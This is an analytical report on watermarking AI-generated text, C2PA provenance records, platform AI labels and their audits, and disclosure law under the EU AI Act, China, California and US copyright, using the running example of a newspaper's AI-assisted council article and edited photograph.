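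Li explains textGrain using the example of a model that is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%, so the average over all keys is still 50%. The choice of word remains partly random even after the key and the preceding words are fixed, and a budget limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use. In some earlier schemes, the key and the preceding words could completely determine the next word, which made repeated answers to the same question too similar.

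At a false-alarm rate of 1%, OpenAI detected about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. The simplified score with d at 0.1 predicts about 70% and 96%, so the illustration's value of d is at least realistic. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

Google has watermarked text in its Gemini chatbot since 2024, but developers had trouble finding out whether it also watermarked text they obtained through its API, which connects Gemini to other software. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, the owner of a small game company in the EU asked because the law required him to mark his game's text. A staff member first answered that the text had no watermark and that Google planned none, but later said that it was watermarked. Google still has no public tool for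 checking text from its hosted models. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the checker in the Gemini app handles only those media.

### Marks that detectors miss

The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Other companies' models use different keys or no watermark at all, and Anthropic's detector can recognise only Claude's. Dathathri and colleagues note that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which people run on their own computers. Text generated before a company adopted watermarking has no mark either. Short passages contain too few word choices for reliable detection, and the EU's code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens. The council summary is right at that limit.

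Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed. In SynthID-Text, the seed for each token depends on the four before it, so replacing one token spoils the evidence there and at the next four positions. If an editor replaced 10% of the tokens at random, only 59% of positions would keep their original token and context. At 25%, only 24% would. Detection declined comparably steeply in OpenAI's tests of textGrain on 400-token texts. Fan reports that it fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. An editor who dislikes the assistant's style could make that many changes to the council article without meaning to hide anything.

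Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, work out the theoretical limits for mixed and edited text. They suppose that in a text of n tokens, the fraction that keeps the mark shrinks in proportion to n⁻ᵖ, and the model's uncertainty about each word in proportion to n⁻ᑫ. For very long texts, textGrain can be detected only if p + q < 1/2, whereas two earlier methods can be detected whenever 2p + q < 1. If the model always has real choices (q = 0), detection by any of the three methods requires the marked fraction to shrink more slowly than 1/√n, as the simplified score also implies. When the model is nearly sure of each word, as it would be in a close translation or a light edit, textGrain is harder to detect than the earlier methods.

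OpenAI says textGrain matched or beat the other approaches it tested, including SynthID's text watermark, but it gave no figures for the comparison. Both claims could be correct, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied limits for very long texts and compared textGrain with other methods.

### The case for marks, and the writers who object

The best argument for watermarks is that they treat honest writers more fairly than style-based detectors do. Text written without AI has no connection to the watermark key, so its score depends on chance, not on whether the author writes plain sentences or learned English late. Whoever runs the test can therefore choose a false-alarm rate in advance. *TextSeal* evaluates SynthID-Text with a z-score instead of its own Bayesian detector partly for this reason, since a false positive in legal or regulatory use can amount to a wrongful accusation. Dathathri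 and colleagues also found that SynthID-Text worked consistently across languages, although Li says that textGrain's settings for English would need retuning for Chinese.

This protection does not cover forgery. United Nations University cites researchers at ETH Zurich who, in 2024, queried watermarked models until they could imitate the pattern, then put it into human-written text with over 80% success for under $50. They tested schemes that others had considered secure. Their results don't establish that anyone can forge Claude's mark today, but they do make it risky to punish someone based on a watermark alone.

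Revolgy's *Claude’s hidden AI watermark* reports that the angriest response to Anthropic's announcement came from people who use Claude only to proofread, and mentions a radio host who had replaced Grammarly with it. Bergmann describes a fear that the mark will be a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI, and argues that it doesn't work that way. He is largely right about light corrections to a short text. The fear is more justified for translators and people writing in a second language, because their text will usually test positive for the watermark no matter how much of the thinking was theirs.

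As with style-based detectors, a watermark test will probably miss a student who disguises a generated essay, but it will flag a reporter who openly uses Claude to translate her own article and doesn't edit the English. Anthropic explains on its help page that Claude may not be the original author, but an employer or teacher who receives a positive result may never read that page. If someone accused the reporter because of a positive result, she couldn't run the test herself. Her newspaper could apply for access, but the result would still be positive, and her best evidence would be her Portuguese draft.

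## From edit records to platform labels

The reporter's photograph could carry a much fuller record of its history than her text can. A watermark in the text shows at most that a model probably chose some of the words, whereas an image editor can attach a signed list of what it did to a picture, when and where. The format for these lists, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta, OpenAI, camera makers and news organisations. By the time a photograph reaches somebody's feed, the list has often been reduced to a tag of two or three words, or removed.

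### What a signed record contains

Each time a tool signs a file, it adds a manifest, a package of statements about that file. C2PA's July 2026 guidance, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*, calls each statement an assertion. One assertion must list actions. The list starts with "created" for a new file or "opened" for an existing one, followed by actions such as "edited" or "placed". Each action can include a time and the name of the software.

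Other assertions describe ingredients, the files used to make this one. An original photograph is the parent of its edited version, a pasted-in picture is a component, and a prompt for an AI model is an input. If an ingredient has its own manifest, the new file's manifest can point to it, so a file can carry a record of all the files it came from.

The tool gathers references to the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key. It also stores a hash of the file's contents, a number that would change if anybody altered the picture. Software can then check who signed the record and whether the picture or the record has changed since, but not whether the record was true when the tool signed it. It also cannot detect that somebody has deleted the whole manifest, because the remaining file looks like any other photograph.

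The most important field for AI labels is the digital source type, which records how a tool made or changed something. C2PA takes its values from a vocabulary that the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry, maintains:

| Source type | When a tool should use it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model generated the whole file, without existing media as its main input | A town square made from a one-line prompt |
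| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | A generative model corrected, enhanced or added to existing material | The photograph without the parked car |
| compositeSynthetic | The file combines several elements, at least one of them AI-generated | The reporter's photograph with an AI-generated crowd pasted in |
| humanEdits | A person made the change | The editor's crop |

A separate AI-disclosure assertion must give the type of model and can add its name, a link to a description of it, the scientific field of the content and the level of human oversight. The tool links the assertion to a particular action or ingredient, so that software can identify which step involved the model. The oversight level seems suited to recording mixed authorship, but it is optional and may be too coarse. The sample value in the guidance, "prompt_guided", could apply both to a reporter who asked a tool to remove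 one parked car and to somebody who asked it to generate an entire town square.

A tool can also record which part of a file AI changed. In a photograph, that part is a shape given in pixels or percentages. In a video it can be a stretch of time and an area of the frame, and in a PDF it can be particular paragraphs. One of C2PA's samples marks three paragraphs of a PDF as an AI-generated executive summary, so a PDF edition of the town-council article could mark its 150-word summary the same way. The web version would be harder to mark because plain text has nowhere to embed a manifest, so the newspaper would have to store the record separately.

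### The photograph without the car

C2PA's guidance includes an almost identical case, a photograph from which a tool removed a tree. The record gives the position of a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 pixels high, and a note explains that a tree used to be there. Suppose that the reporter's photograph is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, that her camera writes Content Credentials, and that the newspaper signs its own version before publishing it. The complete record might look like this:

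| Who signs | Action | Source type | Other details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The camera maker | Created | Digital capture | Time and camera model |
| The image tool's maker | Opened | None | The camera's file is the parent |
| The image tool's maker | Edited | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Time, tool and version; a region of 600 by 350 pixels; "parked car removed" |
| The newspaper | Opened | None | The edited file is the parent |
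| The newspaper | Cropped | humanEdits | Time and software |

A website could use this record to draw a box around the patch of pavement, covering 1.75% of the picture, and explain what used to be there.

### How the record loses detail or disappears

Even a complete record doesn't show whether the car mattered. The image tool would have written the same source type and coordinates for a litter bin in the same rectangle. Only the reporter and her editor would know if the tool had removed evidence. Free-text notes such as "parked car removed" help a person who reads them, but software can't easily rank them by importance. The record also describes the tools used more than whether the edit deceives. If the reporter had covered the car by hand with copied pavement, the source type would be humanEdits and the picture would get no AI label, although it would mislead readers just as much.

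Some editing tools don't work within clear boundaries, so C2PA lets them omit the edited region from the record without invalidating it. A platform could then tell that AI had changed something in the photograph, but not whether it was a car or the entire background.

The source type can mislead too, partly because C2PA's examples use it inconsistently. The tree removal has the expected composite value. In another example, a tool opens an existing file and enhances it with generative AI, but that step has trainedAlgorithmicMedia, the value for wholly generated media. This might be defensible if the value describes the new material rather than the finished picture. But a platform that only searches the file for that value would treat an enhanced photograph as a picture that AI made from scratch.

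Software can also easily make the opposite mistake and miss AI involvement. In the table above, the newest manifest belongs to the newspaper and records only a crop by a person, so software has to follow the parent links back one step to find the AI edit. If it reads only the newest manifest, an entirely AI-generated picture that somebody later cropped would look like human work.

Signers can also shorten the history. The guidance allows for tools that prune or summarise part of a file's history and keep only the source type, and C2PA's implementation guidance accepts that a publisher may want to replace all capture and editing details with its own publishing information. There are good reasons to do this, since a prompt can contain personal information and a camera's record could endanger a source or photographer. But once the newspaper has shortened the history, readers depend on its word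 about the car.

Other files never get a record. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that the developer version of OpenAI's video generator Sora added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials. Meta is on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found in March 2026 that images and videos from Meta's own AI site didn't seem to carry Content Credentials. If a parent file has no manifest, checking software marks the parent's origin as unknown and doesn't report an error.

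Manifests are probably lost most often after publication. Social media platforms resize and compress uploads, and software that does not support C2PA discards the manifest in the process. People can also remove it by accident. When Indicator saved an AI-generated video on a laptop and uploaded it to a different platform, the metadata that many platforms rely on was gone. Cropping also removed it. C2PA calls the metadata "tamper-evident", which applies only while the manifest is still there, so The Washington Post's description of it as "tamperproof" is too generous.

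C2PA's remedy is to keep a second copy of the manifest in a database, where it can be looked up from the picture itself. An invisible watermark in the image can carry an identifier for the record. Software can also compute a fingerprint, a compact summary of how the picture looks that survives resizing, and search the database for a match. Using both guards against someone copying a watermark into a different picture, because the fingerprints would then disagree. This could recover the record of the car after a platform had stripped it, but only if the newspaper had stored the manifest and a reader looked for it. Fingerprints also match only approximately, so C2PA recommends that a person compare the pictures.

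### Meta's label from 2024 to 2026

Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024, relying partly on signals that other companies' tools had left in the files. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which summarises Meta's own case study for the non-profit, reports that labels on minor edits surprised many creators. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on one of his photographs and suspected that Photoshop's cropping tool had triggered it. Other photographers complained of getting the label for small retouches. Somebody who removed a speck of dust with a generative tool could get the same label as somebody who generated the whole scene. Removing the speck with an older retouching tool would have left no signal.

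Unlike "Made with AI", the "AI info" label that replaced it in July 2024 was accurate for a retouched photograph, but only because it was so vague. It applied to both retouched and wholly generated pictures, and viewers had to open it to learn more. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* reports that the panel viewers open includes whether AI created the content or only modified it.

In September 2024 Meta began to treat the two differently in the feed as well. Generated content kept its visible label, while the label for content that AI had only edited moved into the post's menu. This answered the photographers' complaint, but a report on the technology site techyes objected that taking labels off manipulated real images could make it harder for people to avoid being misled, especially as phones gain convincing AI editing tools. The objection is fair. A menu entry would satisfy a photographer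 who had removed dust, but it would do little for a reader who wanted to know whether cars had been parked in the square.

Meta continued to make errors in both directions. In September 2026, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) reported complaints that the "AI Content" label appeared on photographs after minor edits, such as background removal in the design program Canva, while AI-generated images went unlabelled. The site suspected that Meta's system was detecting metadata or traces of processing instead of AI-generated content. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) described the same errors in Spain. These user reports show that the errors happen, but not how often.

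Also in 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ruled on an AI-generated video about the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), the Board asked Meta to use provenance standards to show where media came from at scale, to invest in better detection and labels, and to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.

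#### The rule of December 2026

Until recently, Meta asked creators to declare realistic AI video and audio but not still images. One of its help pages gave an image of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label. On 2 December 2026 Meta extended the requirement to photorealistic images. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, the test is whether someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo". Meta exempts cartoons and other clearly stylised content, as well as minor AI edits such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction.

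A post that breaks the rule stays visible to the creator's followers but drops out of recommendations, and accounts that break it repeatedly can lose recommendations altogether. Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*, reports that creators can restore a post by adding a label or winning an appeal. The same rules apply on Facebook and Threads.

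Instagram also now warns people before they post if a file contains signs of AI, and shows them the signals and, if available, the tool that left them. This is an improvement for mixed work because the person who made the picture sees the evidence while she can still explain it. Instagram has introduced a "camera capture" label for photos and videos taken with its own camera, and says that a post without the label is not necessarily AI.

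The town-council photograph falls in between. Removing an object isn't among Meta's examples of a minor edit, and readers would certainly take the patch of pavement for real. But most of the picture is a real photograph, and KBY Technologies describes both "minor edits" and "reasonably mistake" as judgement calls. Instagram can add the label automatically when it detects signals, so the outcome might depend on whether the reporter's image tool recorded the edit.

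Meta says that a label doesn't reduce a post's reach but a missing label now can. Cautious photographers might therefore label even trivial retouches, which would replace some missing labels with labels that exaggerate AI's role. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects the stricter enforcement to produce more false positives, and Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts whether Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much unlabelled AI material is already on its platforms.

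### YouTube, TikTok and Pinterest

YouTube's rule is mostly about whether a scene really happened. Since March 2024 it has required creators to disclose altered or synthetic content that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene or event. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* exempts clearly unrealistic content, animation, special effects and generative AI used for "production assistance", such as help with a script.

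So if the reporter read out the AI-written summary on camera, YouTube would not require a label, although the assistant chose every word. If she showed the square without the car, it probably would, since YouTube lists altering a real cityscape among its examples of what needs disclosure. This division is sensible for a video platform, but it means viewers can't infer from a missing label who wrote the words. The label appears in the description for most videos, and more prominently on the player for sensitive subjects such as news and elections. The Verge includes YouTube's labels, like Instagram's and TikTok's, among those that viewers can barely see.

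TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, and adds its own labels when it detects AI. Its definition of a significant edit has centred on the main subject, such as a person shown saying something she never said. Under that definition, a change to a car in the background might not count. According to the marketing company Makeinfluence, TikTok announced in May 2024 that it was the first video platform to read Content Credentials. TikTok now reports having labelled more than 3 billion AI-generated videos, but one can't tell whether the system works well without knowing how many it missed.

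Pinterest does most of the labelling itself, using metadata and its own detection software. The label it launched in April 2025 read "AI modified", appeared after people opened an image, and covered both generated and edited pictures. The town-council photograph would be one of the few cases that this wording describes exactly. The wording understates AI's part in a picture made entirely by a model.

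### Amazon's line between generated and assisted books

Since September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), has distinguished AI-generated from AI-assisted content. Its guidelines class text, images and translations as AI-generated if an AI tool created them, even if the author edited them substantially afterwards. Content is AI-assisted if the author created it herself and used AI to brainstorm, edit, refine or check it. Authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated content but not about AI assistance.

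KDP's rule therefore depends on who wrote the first version. A novelist who has a model draft a chapter and then rewrites nearly every sentence must declare it, while one who writes her own chapter and lets a model replace half the words as polish apparently need not, although the second chapter contains far more AI wording. The advantage of the rule is that authors can apply it without software. They usually remember who wrote the first draft, and nobody has to decide how many edits turn a machine's text into a person's.

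If the reporter collected her council coverage into a book and had an assistant translate it, KDP would class the English text as AI-generated even though she wrote the original, just as it would a book the assistant had written from scratch. Her disclosure could still be fairly precise, because Amazon's form has separate questions about text, images and translations, and about how extensively the author edited each.

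Readers don't benefit from that precision. When Amazon introduced the questions, it kept the answers to itself instead of labeling the books. Its own translation service, Kindle Translate, launched in November 2025 with a label that buyers can see. A shopper could therefore learn that Amazon's software had translated one novel, but find no mention of AI on the page of another translated by a competitor's software.

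### What happened when auditors posted marked content

Three audits tested whether platforms' labels appear on uploaded AI content. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks. That month, The Washington Post made one video with Sora, confirmed that its Content Credentials included "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. In March 2026, Indicator repeated its test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

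| Audit | Platforms | Labels that appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indicator, October 2025 | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 of 516 posts (33%); Pinterest was best, at 55% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | Eight | One, on YouTube |
| Indicator, March 2026 | The same five as in October | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

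In the Post's test, YouTube showed its disclosure only to people who opened the description, and the label read "Altered or synthetic content", with no mention of AI. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials, so viewers could not have looked up the record either. A test with one clip can't show how often any one platform removes them, but the same result on all eight is unlikely to be chance.

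In Indicator's larger tests in October 2025, Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos. By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used for the upload and the platform.

IPTC's analysis of the March results suggests that much of the failure comes from mismatched formats. OpenAI and Google put the source type inside a C2PA manifest, while Meta AI puts the same vocabulary in the older photo metadata fields that news agencies have long used. LinkedIn appears to read only C2PA, and it recognised all the OpenAI and Google content and none of Meta's. Pinterest reads both formats and recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content, but it could not interpret Google's more complicated manifest. Missing one generator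 out of three would explain why both platforms scored 67%.

Instagram seemed to read the older fields and ignore C2PA manifests, which would explain much of its poor result. Meta's policy now names both standards, so Meta may have fixed this, but nobody has published a comparable test of the December rule. IPTC recommends that AI tools write the source type in both places, which takes little effort and should help whichever format a platform reads.

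The auditors gave the platforms an easy task. They used well-known tools, some of which had marked the files, and did not try to hide anything. The audits are less informative about mixed work because all three used AI-generated images and videos. They could count missing labels, but not false labels or labels that misstated AI's part. An audit for cases like the town-council photograph would post real pictures with one small AI edit, alongside untouched ones, and check whether the labels distinguished them.

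Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts posts whose "AI info" label somebody saw or clicked on. This helps measure how often people see the label, but it leaves out every AI post that was never labeled.

### Why platforms keep their labels coarse

Instagram explains its label as a response to users, saying that when people come across something that looks real, "they want to know whether it was made with AI". A yes-or-no label is a reasonable answer when the content might be fake, but applying the same label to a photograph that is 98% real causes problems.

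Platforms also depend on information from other companies' tools. Meta says in its policy that it is "not possible to label every AI-generated image, video, or audio", which is clearly true when manifests are missing or versions are incompatible. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute Indicator's findings in 2025 and described AI labelling as a work in progress. A Google spokesperson told The Washington Post that adoption of Content Credentials would take time.

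These reasons explain missing labels better than they explain vague ones. Once a platform has read a manifest, it already has the source type and perhaps the region. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, thinks platforms have the engineers to implement C2PA immediately but lack the will. Both men work for organisations that promote these standards, but the evidence from LinkedIn supports them. Its "CR" badge opens a panel that, according to DAIDAC, can show the software or camera used, the creation date, the organisation that issued the credentials and whether somebody used generative AI.

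A vague label is also safer for the platform. If Instagram said that AI had removed an object when the tool had only sharpened the background, the photographer would have a much stronger complaint than she has about "AI info". More detailed labels would need more reliable records, and edit records don't currently have to include the region edited or a note about what changed.

Privacy is also a reason to hide some fields by default, since prompts and camera details can expose people. But a platform could still show that AI had changed one corner of a photograph without revealing who took it or what they typed. Even LinkedIn's panel, as DAIDAC describes it, has no place to show which part of an image AI changed. A reader who opened it under the town-council photograph would learn that somebody had used generative AI, and which program, but not that there had been a car.

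## Where the law draws the line

Instagram, YouTube and Amazon set their own thresholds for disclosure and can change them at any time. The European Union now has a legal threshold. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026 and creates two separate duties that affect works like the town-council article.

Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and release them under their own name, to mark their systems' output so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to label deepfakes and some AI-written text for the public. A provider's mark doesn't count as a label, because readers can't see it.

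The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain both duties through dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Companies can also sign the Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts, to help show that they comply. Fines for breaching either duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small businesses, including most local newspapers, the cap is the lower of the two.

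In the town-council case, the makers of the assistant and the image tool are the providers, and the newspaper is the deployer. An employee who follows the newspaper's instructions has no separate duty. The newspaper remains the deployer if a freelancer runs the tools on its behalf and under its control. A freelancer who used her own subscription and sold the finished article would probably be a deployer herself. Someone who wrote about the council purely as a hobby would have no duty to label, even if she published an identical page.

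### What the toolmaker must mark

Article 50(2) has no minimum word share. The European Commission counts content that mixes human and AI material as synthetic, so a long human text with one machine-written paragraph falls under the rule. The rule would cover nearly everything without its exceptions for tools that assist with standard editing and for tools that don't substantially alter what the user gave them.

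Standard editing means preparing existing content for publication, for example by correcting its grammar or format, without generating anything new. An edit stops being standard when it materially affects the content's meaning, style or intent. The guidelines give examples on both sides:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting grammar and spelling, minor stylistic polishing | Rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
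| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Transcribing a conversation | Synthesising a particular person's voice |
| Cropping, sharpening, removing dust spots | Removing, replacing or inserting objects or people, if this changes the meaning |
| Turning a black-and-white photograph into a colour one | Extreme colour changes that alter the message |

Some of these are debatable. A model that colours an old photograph has to invent the colours, so it is hard to say that it leaves the content alone. The treatment of style is also unclear. By the definition, an edit that changes only the style goes too far, but the example that needs a mark changes style, structure and meaning together. A model asked to "make this read better" could easily produce something in between, keeping every fact but rewriting half the sentences.

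The translation of the council article needs no mark, although the assistant chose every English word, because the law's test is what happened to the meaning. This is where the law differs most from a measure based on word share. The exemption seems right for a faithful translation, but the guidelines don't say that a translation must be faithful to qualify. An assistant that translated "may close the library" as "will close the library" would have changed the meaning more than most rewrites do.

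The 150-word summary needs a mark in principle, though on its own it is right at the 200-token threshold in the European Commission's code. If the assistant returned the translation and the summary in one response, the output would be well over that threshold.

#### Claude marks translations anyway

If the assistant was Claude, Anthropic's watermark would cover the translation as well as the summary. The guidelines don't require this, because the duty doesn't apply to minor alterations even when the same system can also generate content. But they don't forbid extra marks, and a provider that wanted to leave translations unmarked would need software that could reliably tell requests to translate from requests to summarise. Marking everything is presumably simpler and legally safer.

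The legal exemption depends on whether the AI changed the text's meaning, while the strength of a watermark depends on how many word choices the model had. Proofreading is usually exempt and unlikely to test positive, but a translation is exempt and will usually test positive. Search Engine Journal points out that text reviewed by an editor can also carry a watermark without legally needing a label. An employer who treated a positive result as proof that somebody had broken a disclosure rule would therefore often be wrong.

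#### The parked car, from the toolmaker's side

Removing an object requires a mark only if it "changes meaning and substance". An image tool can't determine whether a removed car matters to a story about the council, so the obvious choice for its maker is to mark every removal rather than risk missing some that require a mark. Providers don't have to keep a full history of the file, but the European Commission encourages signatories to record the type of operation their system carried out, and gives object removal as its example.

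### What the newspaper must label

The duty to label text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This excludes novels, private letters and most advertising copy, but includes text about local politics. One of the European Commission's examples of text that needs a label is an AI-generated summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision, published on a newspaper's website, which is almost exactly the summary in question here.

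The label becomes unnecessary if two conditions hold:

- A person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised real control over it.
- A person or organisation holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers can easily find out who that is and how to contact them.

The review must cover the text's substance. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't count, and neither does an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text.

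The town-council editor should pass this test for the summary. The translation is harder because she reads no Portuguese, but the guidelines require knowledge of the subject and don't mention the source language. An editor who knows the council and confirms the vote by telephone has probably done enough. It would be safer for the reporter to read the English as well.

The guidelines list machine translations reviewed by a person among the texts this exemption covers, which suggests that the duty would otherwise apply to them. So a newspaper that published unchecked machine translations might have to label them, even though the company that made the translation tool doesn't have to mark its output.

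#### AI changes after sign-off

If somebody uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate a text after an editor has approved it, the European Commission treats the result as AI-generated or manipulated, and any substantive change ends the exemption.

If the web desk has the assistant add the 150-word summary after the editor has approved the translated article, the newspaper has to label the article. Correcting a comma wouldn't have this effect, because the change isn't substantive. The risk of missing a required label seems greatest where publishing software adds summaries or rewrites introductions automatically, since nobody may notice that an approved article has changed. The guidelines don't cover whether a second review would restore the exemption, but there seems to be no reason it wouldn't.

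Under the code, a publisher may label only the part that AI generated or manipulated, so a small tag above the summary would be enough, and the newspaper would not have to label the reporter's whole article.

#### The photograph

Editorial review removes the duty to label text, but not the duty to label images. If the altered photograph is a deepfake, the newspaper must label it even if an editor reviewed it carefully.

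The legal definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It covers any AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. It doesn't require a face or an intention to deceive. The picture resembles an existing place, so whether it is a deepfake depends on whether it would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

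The European Commission's guidelines say that editing background details, such as removing a passer-by, may matter too little to make an image a deepfake. They also warn that substantial background editing in journalistic images, beyond standard editorial practice, may affect how people judge authenticity. Removing the parked car looks more like removing the passer-by if the story is about the library budget, but if the story is about illegal parking, the photograph would need a label. The Commission leaves the decision to the facts of each case, which is reasonable but gives little help to an editor on deadline.

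If the newspaper does label the photograph, people must be able to notice the label without searching for it. Information hidden under layers of menus isn't clear enough, so the newspaper could not rely on a menu entry like the one Meta uses for AI-edited pictures. Meta has no duty under Article 50 when it only distributes other people's images, but the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels.

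### From "AI-assisted" to "AI modified"

The first draft of the code, in December 2025, included a formal category for mixed authorship. It would have required publishers to classify deepfakes and published text as either "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), the drafters had "completely removed" these categories by March to make the code simpler and more flexible.

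Part of the idea returned in the final code as a choice of icons. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes three free ones: one for fully AI-generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic "AI" icon to which publishers can add their own explanation. Publishers may use any of them or design an equivalent, and the code no longer requires them to sort their work into categories.

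"Modified" is probably a better word than "assisted" for readers because it describes what happened to the content. An "assisted" article could be one that a model spell-checked or mostly wrote. But "modified" still covers everything from a swapped face to a furnished room. The European Commission encourages signatories to add a second layer that explains what AI changed when a reader selects the icon. A task force is to work on a common version of this layer.

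User tests in several member states influenced the design. People noticed all the icons readily, but versions with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity, and respondents said explicit text made the nature of the content less ambiguous. The code gives no scores or sample sizes, but states that the study will be made public. The finding is plausible, since two capital letters alone don't show what AI did. It doesn't establish that readers who see "AI modified" can guess how much AI changed.

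The icons fit the town-council article only roughly. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* lists AI-generated news summaries as a use for the "generated" icon, but reserves that icon for content with no human-created elements or human editorial control apart from prompting. An editor checked the article's summary, so it needs no icon. Without that check, "generated" would be the closest match, although the summary condenses a reporter's article and every fact in it came from a person. The photograph, if it needs a label, clearly belongs under "modified".

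### China, California and American copyright

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 2025, put duties on more parties. AI services must add visible labels to content that could confuse the public, including text from services that write or edit as a person would, and must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. People who post AI content have to declare it. Platforms have to check uploads and describe them as AI-generated if the metadata contain a label, possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other traces. These descriptions indicate how certain it is that AI was involved, but not how much it contributed.

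The Chinese rules have no general exemption for text that an editor has checked. A user can ask a service for output without the visible label, but she then becomes responsible for labeling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic is now watermarking Claude's text*. It requires companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The Act's disclosure rules don't cover text, which casts doubt on a suggestion by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, that Claude's text watermark may also help Anthropic meet its duties in California. An amendment is due to extend duties to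 large platforms in January 2027.

The US Copyright Office registers only what a human created, so its March 2023 guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material, explain briefly what the human author contributed, and exclude from their claim any AI-generated part that is more than trivial.

The Office had just applied this reasoning to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova with pictures from the image generator Midjourney. In February 2023 it replaced the original registration with a narrower one. Kashtanova kept the copyright in the text and in the selection and arrangement of words and pictures, but not in the individual pictures. Kashtanova had retouched some of them by hand, but the Office judged the changes to one character's mouth too minor to count as authorship. The Office decided on each part of the mixed work separately, which none of the labelling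 laws require.

The regimes disagree most clearly about the reporter's translated article:

| Regime | Who must act | The machine translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 50(2) | The AI provider | No mark required |
| EU, Article 50(4) | The newspaper | No label if a person reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility; otherwise possibly a label |
| China | The AI service, the platform and the person who posts | No express exemption, so probably both a visible and a hidden label |
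| California | Large AI providers | Outside the disclosure rules, which leave out text |
| US copyright registration | The applicant | Probably disclose it and exclude the machine's wording; the reporter's own expression stays protected |

The last row is an inference from the Office's general rule. It would put the Office closer to Amazon, which classes machine translations as AI-generated, than to the European Commission. The rules serve different purposes. Copyright registration exists to establish who created the expression, and a translator creates expression even when she adds no ideas. The EU's marking rule is meant to protect people from deception, and a faithful translation doesn't deceive readers about the council.

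### Does the editorial exemption hide AI use?

Under Article 50(4), a newspaper could publish an article about the council's budget written entirely by a model, with no label, if an editor had checked it properly. Readers could not distinguish it from a reporter's article. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, warned the code's drafters that unlabelled content may pass for human work, a form of the implied un-manipulated effect. *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth* (Koltermann, 2026) offers some evidence for this worry. It describes a study by Sandra Höltervennhoff on AI labels for images, in which people were more likely to take unlabelled content as true. The study didn't test this exemption, and people may respond differently to news text.

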